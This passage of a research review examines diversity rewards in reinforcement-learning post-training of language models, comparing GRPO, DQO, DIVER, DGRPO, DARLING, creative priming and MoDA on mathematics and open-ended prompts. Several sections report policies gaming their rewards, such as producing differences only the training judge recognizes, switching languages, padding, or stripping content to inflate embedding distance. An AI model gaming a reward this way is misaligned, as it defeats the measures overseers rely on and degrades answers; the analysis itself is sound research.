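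Some of this drop comes from the number of pairs that change at each step. Going from one approach to two changes four of the six pairs, while each later step changes only one. Suppose pairs with different approaches are, on average, one standard deviation farther apart than pairs with the same approach, and that the distances vary independently. The mean distance would then be larger for the more varied set 88% of the time in the first comparison and 61% of the time in the other two. Even a measure that responds to approaches would therefore show a similar decline.

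The researchers addressed this by comparing single pairs, which involves no averaging. Cosine distance was the weakest measure on all three models' solutions, and bigram distance was the strongest for two of the models. The researchers conclude that the problem lies in the distances, not the averaging. But the scores for single pairs were in about the same range as those for one approach against two, which suggests that averaging contributes to the later drop. The cause doesn't matter for a mean-distance reward, because adding a third approach to a group that already has two would barely change the reward.

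Bigrams beat embeddings here, which is surprising because embeddings beat word overlap in Tevet and Berant's content test. A likely reason is that a new method in mathematics brings new terms and equations, which directly change the word pairs, whereas an embedder trained to recognize subjects gives similar embeddings to two solutions of the same problem.

### How many approaches survived training

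The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 base models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, for 100 steps on MATH. They tested plain GRPO, DQO and DIVER, a method from Hu, Zhang and colleagues' study of exploration. DIVER gives correct responses a bonus for differing from other responses to the same problem, either in word sequences (measured with BLEU, the overlap score behind self-BLEU) or in equations.

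Their measure of variety, which they call coverage, is the expected number of distinct approaches in 16 correct solutions. They sampled 64 solutions per problem and had the judge sort the correct ones. If $M$ solutions are correct and $n_i$ of them use approach $i$, coverage is

$$\sum_i \left[1 - \binom{M-n_i}{16} \Big/ \binom{M}{16}\right]$$

Each term is the chance that at least one of 16 randomly chosen correct solutions uses that approach. If all 64 solutions are correct and split evenly between two approaches, coverage is 2.00. If 60 use one approach and four use the other, it is 1.69. Because the number of correct solutions drawn is fixed at 16, a model doesn't gain coverage just by being right more often, which is an advantage over pass@k. The results come from 150 problems on which every 3B model, trained or not, produced at least 16 correct solutions. Pass@1 is the accuracy on OlympiadBench.

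| Training | 3B pass@1 | 3B coverage | 7B pass@1 | 7B coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 15.2 | 2.302 | 19.1 | 1.956 |
| GRPO | 27.8 | 1.786 | 37.1 | 1.761 |
| DQO | 26.5 | 1.853 | 31.9 | 1.508 |
| DIVER, word sequences | 28.2 | 1.519 | 38.4 | 1.524 |
| DIVER, equations | 29.3 | 1.884 | 39.4 | 1.573 |

Every form of training lowered coverage. DQO, which uses the embedding reward, lost about an eighth less coverage than GRPO on the 3B model but more than twice as much on the 7B model.

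The small benefit disappeared in repeated runs. Over three random seeds on the 3B model, coverage averaged 1.707 with GRPO and 1.690 with DQO, with standard deviations of 0.091 and 0.141. DQO also scored slightly lower when Claude judged the original 3B runs, at 1.766 against 1.791. The evidence for a loss relative to the base model is much stronger, since every method's three-seed average was more than four standard deviations below it. The paper reports no repeated runs for the 7B model. If those runs vary as much as the 3B runs, DQO's deficit of 0.253 is only about 1.5 standard deviations of the difference between two runs, which is weak evidence that the reward does harm.

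After 200 training steps on the 3B model, DQO had higher coverage than GRPO (1.587 versus 1.450) but lower accuracy (25.9% versus 31.4%). DQO's accuracy was no better than after 100 steps, while GRPO's had risen. Coverage falls as training proceeds, so DQO's coverage may be higher because the model learned less and kept more of its original variety. GRPO after 100 steps had both higher accuracy and higher coverage than DQO after 200.

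The paper also doesn't name the quality reward DQO received, and says only that settings it doesn't list come from each method's official implementation. In their own experiments with DQO, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter reward model even for mathematics, to stop the padding. If the audit kept that reward model, GRPO learned from correctness and DQO from a general quality score, which could explain DQO's lower accuracy. The difference in coverage would then not be due to the determinant alone. If the audit used an outcome reward instead, the padding could have returned.

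DQO's default embedder reads only the first 256 word pieces of a response. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues kept mathematics responses to 256 tokens, so the limit hardly mattered, but the audit allowed 4,096. If the audit kept the embedder and its default limit, the reward depended only on the opening of each long solution, where most of the shared setup is.

### More variety within the same approach

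DIVER's results show most clearly how a measure of diversity can hold up while approaches disappear. Both of its diversity scores stayed high during training, yet coverage fell below the base model's. To find out what the word-sequence reward had increased, the researchers split the mean distance between solutions into two parts:

$$\mathrm{TD} = \alpha\,\mu_{\text{same}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mu_{\text{different}}$$

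TD is textual diversity, $\alpha$ is the share of pairs with the same approach, and the two $\mu$ terms are the mean distances for pairs with the same and with different approaches. Between steps 25 and 100, 80.6% of the rise in textual diversity came from larger distances between solutions with the same approach. This figure is for a BLEU-based reward, and the paper gives no breakdown for DQO's embedding reward.

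The percentage is also less striking than it looks, because most pairs share an approach when coverage is low. If 80% of pairs share an approach and rewording increases every distance by the same amount, those pairs automatically account for 80% of the rise. The figure is still good evidence that the rise didn't come mainly from a larger share of pairs with different approaches. The result for the equation reward is cleaner because the researchers compared sets of four solutions with a fixed mix of approaches. Equation diversity rose sharply in sets with one approach and stayed fairly stable in sets with two.

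Hu, Zhang and colleagues argued that their method, DIVER, produces more than surface variation, citing a language-model judge that ranked its responses first in 76.4% of comparisons. The judge assessed completeness, logical consistency, relevance and efficiency, which are qualities of a single response, so its ranking doesn't show whether several responses use different approaches. The two findings are compatible because a diversity bonus can improve accuracy or the quality of reasoning without producing more approaches.

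Using fewer approaches hurts a model's results when it gets several attempts. A separate test gave models written plans to follow and compared equally large sets of solutions that covered one, two or four plans. With 16 solutions from a 3B model, going from one plan to four raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 81.7% to 86.2%, and the accuracy of the most common answer from 58.1% to 64.9%. The gains were smaller when GPT-4o-mini wrote its own plans, at 2.1 and 2.4 percentage points.

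### A judge as the reward

If a judge can recognize an approach and embeddings can't, the obvious remedy is to use the judge in the reward. Hu, Zhang and colleagues had suggested this as future work, and *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* reports an attempt. Because GPT-5.2 would have been expensive to run throughout training, the researchers used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model. It sorted the correct responses in each group by approach, and a response that shared its approach with $n-1$ others received a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$. They also tried $1/n$ and a smoothed version of the square root. The table shows the 3B model's coverage as measured by the training judge and by GPT-5.2, which was not used in the reward.

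| Training | Coverage, Qwen (training judge) | Coverage, GPT-5.2 (held-out judge) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.031 | 2.302 |
| GRPO | 1.702 | 1.786 |
| Judge reward, square root | 1.657 | 1.426 |
| Judge reward, smoothed square root | 1.786 | 1.499 |
| Judge reward, 1/n | 1.708 | 1.492 |

With the square-root reward, coverage fell by 18% according to the training judge, Qwen, and by 38% according to the held-out judge, GPT-5.2. All three versions ended below plain GRPO by GPT-5.2's count. GPT-5.2 counted more approaches than Qwen in solutions from the base model and GRPO, but fewer in solutions from every policy trained on Qwen's judgments. With the square-root reward, this reversal happened within the first few steps. The researchers conclude that the policy learned to produce differences that only the training judge recognizes.

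The reversal supports that explanation, although in a typical case of reward hacking the measured score climbs. Here, coverage fell well below the base model's even by Qwen's count, and only the smoothed version ended clearly above GRPO. The paper doesn't report how well Qwen agrees with the human labels, so a weak judge could have caused some of the failure before the policy exploited it.

DIVER adds the bonus before GRPO's normalization, which magnifies small differences in all-correct groups, so the judge's mistakes probably did more harm. If the judge assigns seven of eight correct responses to one approach and the eighth to a separate one, all three bonus formulas produce the same advantages, which may be why the three versions gave such similar results.

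A judge that agrees with people about ordinary solutions is therefore not necessarily a safe replacement for an embedder, since a policy can exploit the errors of either. A second judge revealed the problem early in this experiment, so using one to check a few saved versions of the policy would be an easy precaution. The second judge would have to be a different model from the training judge, preferably one whose verdicts people have checked on solutions written after training. The human labels in this study cover only solutions from untrained base models.

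The researchers acknowledge that their study covers only mathematics with fixed answers and small to medium-sized models, and that the judge-reward experiment used only one model size. They also note that they tested only a selection of diversity measures and training methods, and that they offer no general way to preserve approaches during training.

They did find that including different approaches in training examples helped. They fine-tuned two copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on responses that each contained three solutions. One copy was trained on three approaches to each problem, and the other on one approach in three formats. When prompted for three solutions per response, the copy trained on different approaches averaged 67.6% correct on OlympiadBench, and the copy trained on different formats averaged 55.5%. Some of that gap may come from the formats, since one of them was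 a terse list of equations. When prompted for one solution, the two copies scored 69.0% and 68.3%. The gain was also concentrated on problems where the model could already carry out the alternative approaches.

A more successful judge reward comes from Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*. Their judge, a larger model from the policy's own family, also sorts the responses in a group by strategy. But the result multiplies the advantage after normalization:

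$$A_i = \frac{1}{f_i^{\,a}} \cdot \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\operatorname{sd}(r)}$$

Here $f_i$ is the number of responses with the same strategy as response $i$, and $a$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. When every response is correct, all the advantages are zero, so the judge's sorting has no influence. In a group with both correct and incorrect responses, a correct response keeps a positive advantage no matter how common its strategy is. A mistake by the judge can therefore change the size of an update but not its direction, which makes the reward harder to exploit than an added bonus.

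With a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the average pass@k over 1 to 64 attempts on AIME competition problems from 0.116 with GRPO to 0.160. For 20 AIME problems, Hu, Wang and colleagues also compared by hand the model's correct solutions among 32 attempts with a list of methods from published human solutions. The trained model used more of the listed methods than the original model on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it used all five listed methods, while the original used two.

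This is better evidence of new strategies than a rise in embedding distance, but the judge's effect remains uncertain. The comparison is with the model before training, not one trained with plain GRPO, and it counts methods among 32 attempts rather than among equal numbers of correct solutions. The four improvements came on the most complex problems, where a more accurate model would have more correct solutions to count. Measuring coverage in 16 correct solutions, for both this method and GRPO, would show whether the judge or greater accuracy explains the improvements.

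## Mean-distance rewards in open-ended answers

Stories, jokes and recommendations have no correct answer to check, so training on them has to rely on a learned quality score. Variety is also useful in these tasks, since a person who asks for a story twice usually wants two different ones.

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, used mean distance to train story writers, though as a weight on training examples and not as a reward. They started from direct preference optimization (DPO). Each DPO example is a pair of responses to one prompt, and training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. Their variant, DDPO, multiplies the loss on each pair by a weight $\delta_w$, which grows with the preferred response's mean distance from all the other responses to the prompt:

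$$-\,\delta_w \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response to prompt $x$, $y_l$ is the other one, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, and $\beta$ is a constant. The weights for each prompt have a minimum of 0 and an average of 1. Three stories with mean distances of 0.30, 0.32 and 0.40 get weights of 0, 0.5 and 2.5. Distances of 0.300, 0.302 and 0.310 would give the same weights, so the rescaling magnifies small differences much as GRPO's division by the standard deviation does. A pair whose preferred story is the most typical one for its prompt gets a weight of 0 and has no effect on training.

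The data were 421,330 stories that people posted in reply to 95,805 prompts on a Reddit forum. Upvotes determined which story in a pair counted as better. At least half of the prompts had only two stories, which are equally far from each other, so the weighting changes nothing for those prompts.

### What the weighting did for stories

Chung and colleagues computed the weights in three ways. The semantic version used jina-embeddings-v3, and the style version used an embedder trained to tell whether two texts have the same author. The mixed version took the geometric mean of the two weights. The semantic and style versions each raised the kind of diversity they targeted, and the mixed version raised both. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the mixed version came close to the human stories in semantic diversity and fell slightly below them in style diversity. The Decoder's *Midjourney develops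 new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* reports an overall 23% gain in diversity and a 5% loss in quality.

Both figures depend on imperfect measures. The same embedders produced the training weights and the diversity scores. The quality score came from a model trained to predict upvotes, and its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.51 with actual upvotes.

A human evaluation gives better evidence about content, because the raters read summaries, which hide most differences in style. Five members of the research team compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them. They found the mixed version's set more varied than GPT-4o's in every comparison. This is weak evidence about the weighting, however, since models trained on the same Reddit stories without it were already more varied than GPT-4o. Against plain DPO, the raters chose the weighted model's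 set as more varied in 62% of comparisons and the DPO model's in 26%. They often disagreed on these choices. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

One of the published examples uses a prompt in which someone speaks to a trembling new king. All four GPT-4o stories are about someone nervous in a new position. The weighted model's four are about a president who cannot take a life, a couple sheltering from a storm, a child who meets spirits while diving, and a young bear prince. Judging by their one-sentence summaries, the storm and diving stories have little to do with the prompt.

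Quality fell when the researchers limited the data to four stories per prompt. They suspected that zero weights were the cause. The mixed version gives zero weight to the story most typical in meaning and to the one most typical in style, so up to two of the four stories can drop out. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored quality to the level of plain DPO but lost some of the gain in semantic diversity.

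Some features of stories may become more uniform even when such methods work as intended. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a workshop paper, reports that the emotional arcs and types of opening in a model's stories still became less varied under training designed to preserve diversity. It criticizes earlier research for judging success by word overlap and embeddings.

### Three rewards for a model's own samples

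People wrote every text in the DDPO data, so a high weight could only favour one human story over another. DDPO never rewarded the model for distances between its own outputs, so the model could not exploit them. Diversified GRPO (DGRPO), by Albalak and colleagues, lacks this protection because it applies the same idea to samples that the policy writes during training. As described earlier, its reward is a gated quality score times group distance. A second version also multiplies by reference distance, the mean distance from eight answers that the model gave before training.

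They compared it with two alternatives. One is DARLING, from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. DARLING uses a classifier to sort a group of $G$ responses into clusters with equivalent meanings. A response in a cluster of size $n_i$ receives its quality score times

$$D_i = \frac{G - n_i}{G - 1}$$

Suppose two of four jokes about programming rely on the double meaning of "bug" and the other two are each different. The two "bug" jokes get a diversity score of 2/3 and the others get 1. Once all the answers in a group count as different, rewording them can't raise their diversity scores further, but it can still increase an embedding distance. Li and colleagues trained the classifier on 1,000 human-labelled pairs of responses, and it agreed with human labels on 78% of new pairs.

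The other alternative is the paper's main method, creative priming, in which the policy writes primers for a frozen model. For a prompt about what a time traveller would notice first, the primer suggests looking for an object that shouldn't exist in that era, and the frozen model then describes a carved obsidian tablet with faintly pulsing strands of metal in its cracks. The primer's reward has six factors, which are five embedding distances and a language-model judge's score for the primer itself. The version without reference distance drops one of the five distances.

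All three methods trained Qwen3-8B on 21,075 open-ended prompts with groups of eight. The training distances came from Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. Each trained model then gave 64 answers to each of the 100 prompts in NoveltyBench. For evaluation, Albalak and colleagues used a held-out embedder, jina-embeddings-v5-text-small, so that a model could not score well merely by exploiting quirks of the training embedder. They also counted distinct clusters with NoveltyBench's classifier and had a large language model score quality out of 100.

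| Training | Mean pairwise distance | Quality | Distinct clusters | Distinct clusters after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.123 | 90.5 | 18.1 | – |
| DGRPO | 0.260 | 87.5 | 37.1 | 6.0 |
| DARLING | 0.117 | 93.6 | 20.5 | 1.8 |
| Creative priming | 0.312 | 88.2 | 39.5 | 16.1 |
| DGRPO with reference distance | 0.340 | 77.3 | 33.4 | 7.6 |
| DARLING with reference distance | 0.180 | 88.4 | 28.1 | 16.4 |
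| Creative priming with reference distance | 0.334 | 85.7 | 45.3 | 22.8 |

The last column counts only answers that exceed the untrained model's average quality on the same prompt and are at least 0.2 away from all 64 of that model's answers.

### A real gain in content

Without reference distance, DGRPO raised the number of distinct clusters from 18.1 to 37.1 and lowered quality by three points. The classifier that counted the clusters is not an embedding distance and was not part of DGRPO's reward, so the increase is good evidence that the policy gave more kinds of answers. This version of DGRPO used the simplest reward in the comparison, but its cluster count was close to the 39.5 of creative priming, which used the most elaborate, and the 95% intervals overlap.

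The exact size of the gain is less certain. NoveltyBench's classifier agreed with human labels 79% of the time in a test by Li and colleagues. It also accepts at most 512 tokens, probably for both of the answers it compares combined. Two average answers from the untrained model total about 520 tokens, so the classifier may have missed differences near the end of long answers, while it would have read short ones in full.

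The filtered count is much lower, at 6.0, but the filter is strict. It keeps only answers that are far from every known answer of the untrained model. This version of DGRPO never had to meet that requirement, and its answers were on average only 0.14 from the closest known answer. A policy can also give many good new answers to a prompt while still giving the usual ones.

Another test by Albalak and colleagues provides further evidence that DGRPO's policy learned varied content. They used the version with reference distance to write primers for the untrained model. After the same filtering, the resulting answers had a Vendi Score of 2.79, compared with 1.48 when the untrained model wrote its own primers and 4.70 when the policy trained for priming wrote them.

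### Answers of 23 tokens

Adding reference distance to DGRPO's reward lowered quality by another ten points, to 77.3, and changed how the policy wrote. The table compares the untrained model with the three methods, each trained with reference distance.

| Feature | Before training | DGRPO | DARLING | Creative priming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 260.8 | 22.7 | 410.0 | 140.6 |
| Words per sentence | 12.9 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 20.9 |
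| Answers with bold text | 81% | 0.5% | 88% | 40% |
| Answers with a list | 43% | 0.5% | 86% | 8% |
| Answers with a header | 25% | 0.1% | 46% | 0.4% |
| Function-word divergence | – | 0.087 | 0.138 | 0.045 |

DGRPO's answers shrank by 91% and lost nearly all their formatting. When asked to name a UFC fighter, the untrained model named Conor McGregor and added a sentence about his career. The DGRPO policy gave only Khabib Nurmagomedov's name and nickname.

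Dropping the extra sentence probably increased that answer's distance more than changing the fighter did. To see why, suppose as a simple model that 70% of an answer's embedding comes from filler that all the usual answers share and 30% from the fighter, and that the filler and the different fighters are all at right angles to one another. The table gives the distance from a usual answer.

| New answer | Distance from the usual answer |
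|---|---|
| Same fighter, same filler | 0 |
| Different fighter, same filler | 0.16 |
| Same fighter, no filler | 0.61 |
| Different fighter, no filler | 1.00 |

Removing the filler from the *same* answer gives almost four times as much reference distance as naming a new fighter in the usual format. If the answers name different fighters, group distance also rises, from 0.16 between two answers with the filler to 1 between two without it. Real embeddings of two fighters are closer together than this, so the true changes would be smaller but in the same direction. A policy can also remove the filler on every prompt, which is much easier to learn than finding a new idea for each one. The effect would be larger if the embedder tends to place short texts farther apart.

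The quality gate did little to prevent this. It gives half credit at a reward-model score of −5 and 99.3% at a score of 0, so an answer that falls from a very high score to 0 loses less than 1% of its reward. Albalak and colleagues tried to protect quality by raising the gated score to a power of up to 2, but judged quality stayed between 76.5 and 80.1. This is unsurprising, since 0.993 squared is still about 0.99. A higher threshold would have better tested whether a quality gate can limit the effect of the distance reward, but they don't report one.

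Some of the resulting answers were poor. One answer to a prompt asking for a reputed job was "leadership, vision, execution", which scored 17 for quality. An answer to a question about the coolest unsolved problem was "primes + even numbers = infinity." It scored 11 for quality, but its distance from the untrained model's closest answer was 0.46, greater than that of many good answers.

### Why a held-out embedder didn't catch it

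Measured with the held-out embedder, the terse policy looked like a success. Between the two versions of DGRPO, the mean pairwise distance rose from 0.260 to 0.340, and the mean distance from the untrained model's closest answer rose from 0.141 to 0.256. But quality fell by ten points, and greater distance no longer came with more kinds of answer, since the number of distinct clusters went from 37.1 to 33.4, a drop that could be noise.

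A second embedder is useful when a policy has found an error specific to the first. But the terse answers do share fewer words and less structure with each other and with the old answers, and any embedder that encodes the whole text will produce distances that reflect this. Both distances accurately measured how much the texts differed. The mistake was to treat that difference as a change of content. Length, formatting, distinct clusters and judged quality, which can all be measured without an embedder, revealed the problem.

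### Style under the other two rewards

Replacing group distance with a classifier didn't keep the style stable either. Albalak and colleagues measured style by how often the answers used common function words such as "the" and "of", which carry little information about the topic. If $P$ and $R$ are the word distributions of the trained and untrained models and $M$ is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

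$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w R(w)\log\frac{R(w)}{M(w)}$$

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical. DARLING had the highest divergence of the three methods, at 0.138. Its answers became more than 50% longer, and 86% of them contained lists. When asked about the UFC fighter, it also named Nurmagomedov, but then added an analysis in bullet points.

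The classifier may not be the cause, because the version of DARLING in these measurements also had reference distance in its reward, so an embedding distance still rewarded changes of style. DARLING also uses the raw reward-model score, without DGRPO's gate, so longer and more heavily formatted answers may have continued to receive higher rewards. An example from Li and colleagues, whose version has no reference distance, suggests that the quality score causes the length. A shopper asks for a single shop for leather wallets and says that no reasoning is needed. The original 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" four times. After DARLING training, it named three different shops over four answers, a clear gain in content, but gave a paragraph of reasons each time.

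Creative priming had the lowest divergence, at 0.045, but its style also changed, with answers 46% shorter than the untrained model's, much longer sentences and few lists. Albalak and colleagues attribute the low divergence to the separation between the model that supplies ideas and the model that writes. This is plausible, because the writer is frozen and the policy can influence its style only through guidance. But the policy's prompt template also specified guidance on content and not on style, tone or formatting, and the judge gave low marks to guidance about presentation. DGRPO and DARLING had nothing similar, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the two-stage design from that of the prompt and judge.

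Reference distance helped DARLING and creative priming more than it helped DGRPO. With DARLING, it raised the number of distinct clusters from 20.5 to 28.1 and lowered quality by 5.2 points. With creative priming, it raised the number of clusters from 39.5 to 45.3 and lowered quality by 2.5 points. It seems to do the most damage when the policy can change its style freely and quality above a low threshold hardly counts.

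### Larger groups

A policy has more chances to discover good unusual answers when it draws more samples per prompt, so Albalak and colleagues retrained DGRPO, with reference distance, using larger groups.

| Group size | Distance from closest untrained answer | Mean pairwise distance | Quality | Distinct clusters | Distinct clusters after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.256 | 0.340 | 77.3 | 33.4 | 7.6 |
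| 16 | 0.269 | 0.338 | 74.7 | 33.9 | 7.9 |
| 32 | 0.280 | 0.316 | 81.5 | 35.8 | 15.3 |
| 64 | 0.335 | 0.286 | 69.1 | 24.5 | 9.7 |

As the groups grew, the answers moved farther from the untrained model's but closer to one another. With groups of 64, the policy had the greatest reference distance of any system in the study but fewer distinct clusters than DGRPO had with groups of eight. Groups of 32 gave the best results, but their filtered count of 15.3 was below creative priming's 22.8.

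The researchers see this as support for what they call the creative paradox, the idea that reinforcing successful answers makes them more common, which works against creativity. A more ordinary explanation also fits. Larger groups give less noisy updates, so the policy optimizes the reward more thoroughly, and a fixed habit that separates every answer from the old ones raises this reward. The error in GRPO's group average that Gao, Shi and colleagues described is an unlikely cause, because it shrinks slightly as groups grow. Quality also varies across the four group sizes without a clear pattern, and some of the differences are probably noise because each size had only one training run.

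### How fair the comparison is

Creative priming is the researchers' own method, and several of their choices favour it. They define creativity as quality combined with distance from a reference set, which is what the filtered count measures. Creative priming generated eight answers for each of its eight primers, or 64 per prompt, while DGRPO generated eight per prompt. DGRPO with groups of 64 generates as many answers but lacks the extra feedback that creative priming gets from the judge.

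The test of DARLING raises other doubts. Albalak and colleagues trained DARLING for ten epochs and DGRPO for two. DARLING with reference distance had 18.3 distinct clusters after two epochs, almost the same as the untrained model, and peaked at 29.9 after six. DARLING's original design also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Li and colleagues found that leaving it out raised their 8-billion-parameter model's distinct answers per prompt on NoveltyBench from 3.35 to 5.49. Albalak and colleagues include the division in their general description of training. If they kept it for DARLING, they tested a weaker version of the method.

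Short answers are not always worse. The prompt about UFC fighters required only a name, and the other systems all gave more than that. The quality judge scored completeness, conciseness and surprise on every prompt, so a one-line answer could lose points for leaving out things nobody had requested. Even so, the judge gave 93 to DGRPO's single line about the time traveller, which ends "your reflection becomes a sale". The paper doesn't break quality down by type of prompt, so the average of 77.3 doesn't separate answers that are suitably brief from those that fail because they are too short to be useful.

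Creative priming also failed sometimes. One primer asked for a personally urgent problem, and the frozen model just repeated the user's question, which scored 0. When the request was for a dad joke, another primer led to the same scarecrow joke that the untrained model tells. The method also needs two rounds of generation for every answer, but its primers worked with models not used in training. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the writer, the number of distinct clusters rose from 2.8 to 28.5 and quality rose from 90.2 to 94.3.

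### When new word sequences earn the reward

Rewarding unusual wording takes less compute because it needs neither an embedder nor a classifier. Li and colleagues tested this by redefining a response's diversity as the share of its four-word sequences that appear in no other response to the prompt. On open-ended prompts, their 8-billion-parameter model gave 5.28 distinct answers per prompt before training and 2.08 after training for quality alone. It gave 3.59 after training with the word-sequence reward and 5.49 with the classifier. Quality scores were similar with both.

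In mathematics the same reward failed more visibly. The policy often switched to another language or added remarks about the problem's difficulty. Both easily produce sequences that no sibling solution contains. If half of a solution's 200 sequences are unique, adding 100 more that are all unique raises its diversity from 0.50 to 0.67, and the solution still receives the full quality score if its final answer is correct.

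With a 4-billion-parameter model, average pass@1 over four competition sets was 22.5% with the word-sequence reward, 23.4% with plain GRPO and 26.9% with the classifier. Pass@128 was 54.5%, 53.4% and 61.0%, in the same order. The researchers don't report how often the model switched languages, so it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy the switching explains. The failure resembles the padding in DQO, where irrelevant text after a correct answer raised an embedding-based reward.

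### The objection to multiplying quality by diversity

DGRPO and DARLING both multiply quality by diversity so that neither can earn a reward alone. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, object that the product can rank a worse policy above a better one. They use an example with three possible answers, of which A and B are worth 1 and C is worth 0. If any two different answers are a distance of 1 apart, the expected product for a policy that gives answer $a$ with probability $p_a$ is

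$$\sum_a p_a\, r_a\, (1 - p_a)$$

where $r_a$ is the answer's worth.

| Policy | Average quality | Quality times group distance |
|---|---|---|
| A 95%, B 5% | 1.0 | 0.095 |
| A 50%, C 50% | 0.5 | 0.250 |
| A 50%, B 50% | 1.0 | 0.500 |

A policy that gives a worthless answer half the time scores higher than one that always gives a good answer but rarely varies it. The highest-scoring policy in the table is still the right one, and GX-Chen and colleagues accept that the optimum can lie at or near the highest quality. But it doesn't always lie there, because if B were not available, the product would be highest for a policy that gave the worthless answer half the time.

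GRPO doesn't follow this ranking exactly, because it compares responses within a group. In any group that contains both A and C, A gets a positive reward and C gets zero, so the update favours A. The objection is stronger when quality is graded. An answer with a quality of 0.3 and a distance of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.27, while one with a quality of 0.9 and a distance of 0.2 gets only 0.18. Some of DGRPO's terse answers probably got larger rewards than better answers in this way.

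Adding the quality and diversity terms instead of multiplying them does not clearly help. When Li and colleagues standardized the two terms and added them, the model gave 5.23 distinct answers per prompt, compared with 5.49 with multiplication, and quality was about the same. GX-Chen and colleagues raise a similar objection to added bonuses, which also trade quality against variety.

Their alternative, ROSA, is based on the idea that people want varied answers because a prompt leaves their preferences uncertain. It uses several reward functions, each representing a different preference, and scores a group by its best answer under each one. A policy therefore gains from variety only when different answers suit different preferences, and no distance is involved. In one small test with two exactly opposite preferences, ROSA learned to satisfy both, while a multiplicative bonus learned nothing.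 This result was almost inevitable, because the two preferences average to zero and multiplying that by any diversity score still gives zero. A more informative mathematics test used four reward functions, each accepting correct answers in a different range of lengths. ROSA's policy produced answers in all four ranges and was as accurate as one from ordinary training, but the researchers had to choose to vary length and set the ranges themselves.

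## Penalties and named dimensions as repairs

ROSA avoids embedding distance by having researchers decide in advance what should vary. A less drastic repair is to keep the distance and block the known ways of exploiting it. Hu, Zhang and colleagues did this on a small scale in mathematics, where variety is much easier to produce than a correct answer to a hard problem. They capped the diversity bonus in addition to using a correctness gate. *Forty Shades of Blue* (September 2026) adds more safeguards and applies them to open-ended prompts.

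### Guards around a distance

The paper's method, MoDA (mode-conditioned diversity alignment), samples six responses to each prompt. All six come from the same policy, but each has a different instruction, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6", so the policy can learn a different way of answering for each number. After training, users can leave out the role and get one ordinary answer. The reward for response $y_i$ is

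$$r_i = \lambda_q\, q_i + \lambda_d\, g_i\, \frac{N_1(y_i)}{2} - p_i$$

Here $N_1(y_i)$ is the cosine distance from $y_i$ to its closest sibling, and $q_i$ is a quality term. The gate $g_i$ is 1 if the response reaches a quality threshold and 0 otherwise. The last term, $p_i$, is the sum of penalties for excess length, the wrong language, and leaked formatting or role labels.

The threshold depends on the prompt. Before training, a reward model scores five answers from the original model, and their minimum, maximum and mean set the threshold:

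$$\tau = s_{\min} + \alpha\,(s_{\max} - \bar s)$$

DGRPO's fixed threshold let an answer become much worse with almost no penalty, as long as it stayed above a low bar. MoDA's threshold is higher on prompts that the original model answers well, but with only five reference answers, one bad answer can lower it a great deal. The paper doesn't state $\alpha$, but if it is 0.5, scores of 10, 12, 13, 14 and 16 give a threshold of 11.5, while scores of 2, 14, 14, 15 and 15 give 3.5, even though four of those five answers are good.

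Most of the guards address failures seen in earlier projects. Only the distance to the closest sibling counts, so near-copies gain nothing from a distant third answer. The gate withholds the distance reward from irrelevant or broken text. A response that fails the gate still counts as a neighbour, but it can only lower its siblings' distances. Since the reward model scores the whole response, it may also catch padding after a correct answer, which Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues stopped in the same way. The language penalty addresses the switching that Li and colleagues saw with their word-sequence reward. The penalty for role labels stops a response from gaining distance by stating its number.

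Some of these guards are weak at the published weights. Distance has a weight of 100, so an extra 0.1 of cosine distance adds 5 to the reward. Quality hardly affects the reward once a response passes the gate, because the quality term can then add only about 0.5, the same as an extra 0.01 of distance. This assumes that the "base reward" in the paper's settings is the quality term's maximum.

The language penalty has a weight of 0.1 for two of the three base models. If the mismatch score runs from 0 to 1, switching languages reduces the reward by at most as much as an extra 0.002 of distance increases it. With the third model, GLM-4-9B, the policy mixed languages so badly that the researchers raised the weight. The new weight is 100 in the text but 10 in the list of settings. They also report that quality sometimes drops without this penalty. The gate alone therefore doesn't prevent language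 switching, although the researchers credit it with doing so in the abstract.

### What the guards achieved

Simple counts show that MoDA increased variety of content. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original Qwen3-8B. When asked for a well-received book, the original named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times, while the six roles each named a different book. But four of those titles contain "night" or "midnight", so the policy may have been drawing on a rather narrow set.

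The next table shows mean pairwise cosine distance and answer quality before and after training. Infinite-Chat is a collection of open-ended user prompts, HypoBench tasks require hypotheses that explain a dataset, and PreScience tasks require a follow-up paper to earlier research. Each test has its own quality scale.

| Test | Distance, no hidden reasoning | Quality | Distance, with hidden reasoning | Quality |
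|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite-Chat | 0.132 → 0.482 | – | 0.136 → 0.909 | – |
| NoveltyBench | 0.224 → 0.470 | 4.58 → 5.47 | 0.258 → 0.800 | 4.90 → 3.39 |
| HypoBench | 0.144 → 0.547 | 4.03 → 3.80 | 0.164 → 0.875 | 3.93 → 3.71 |
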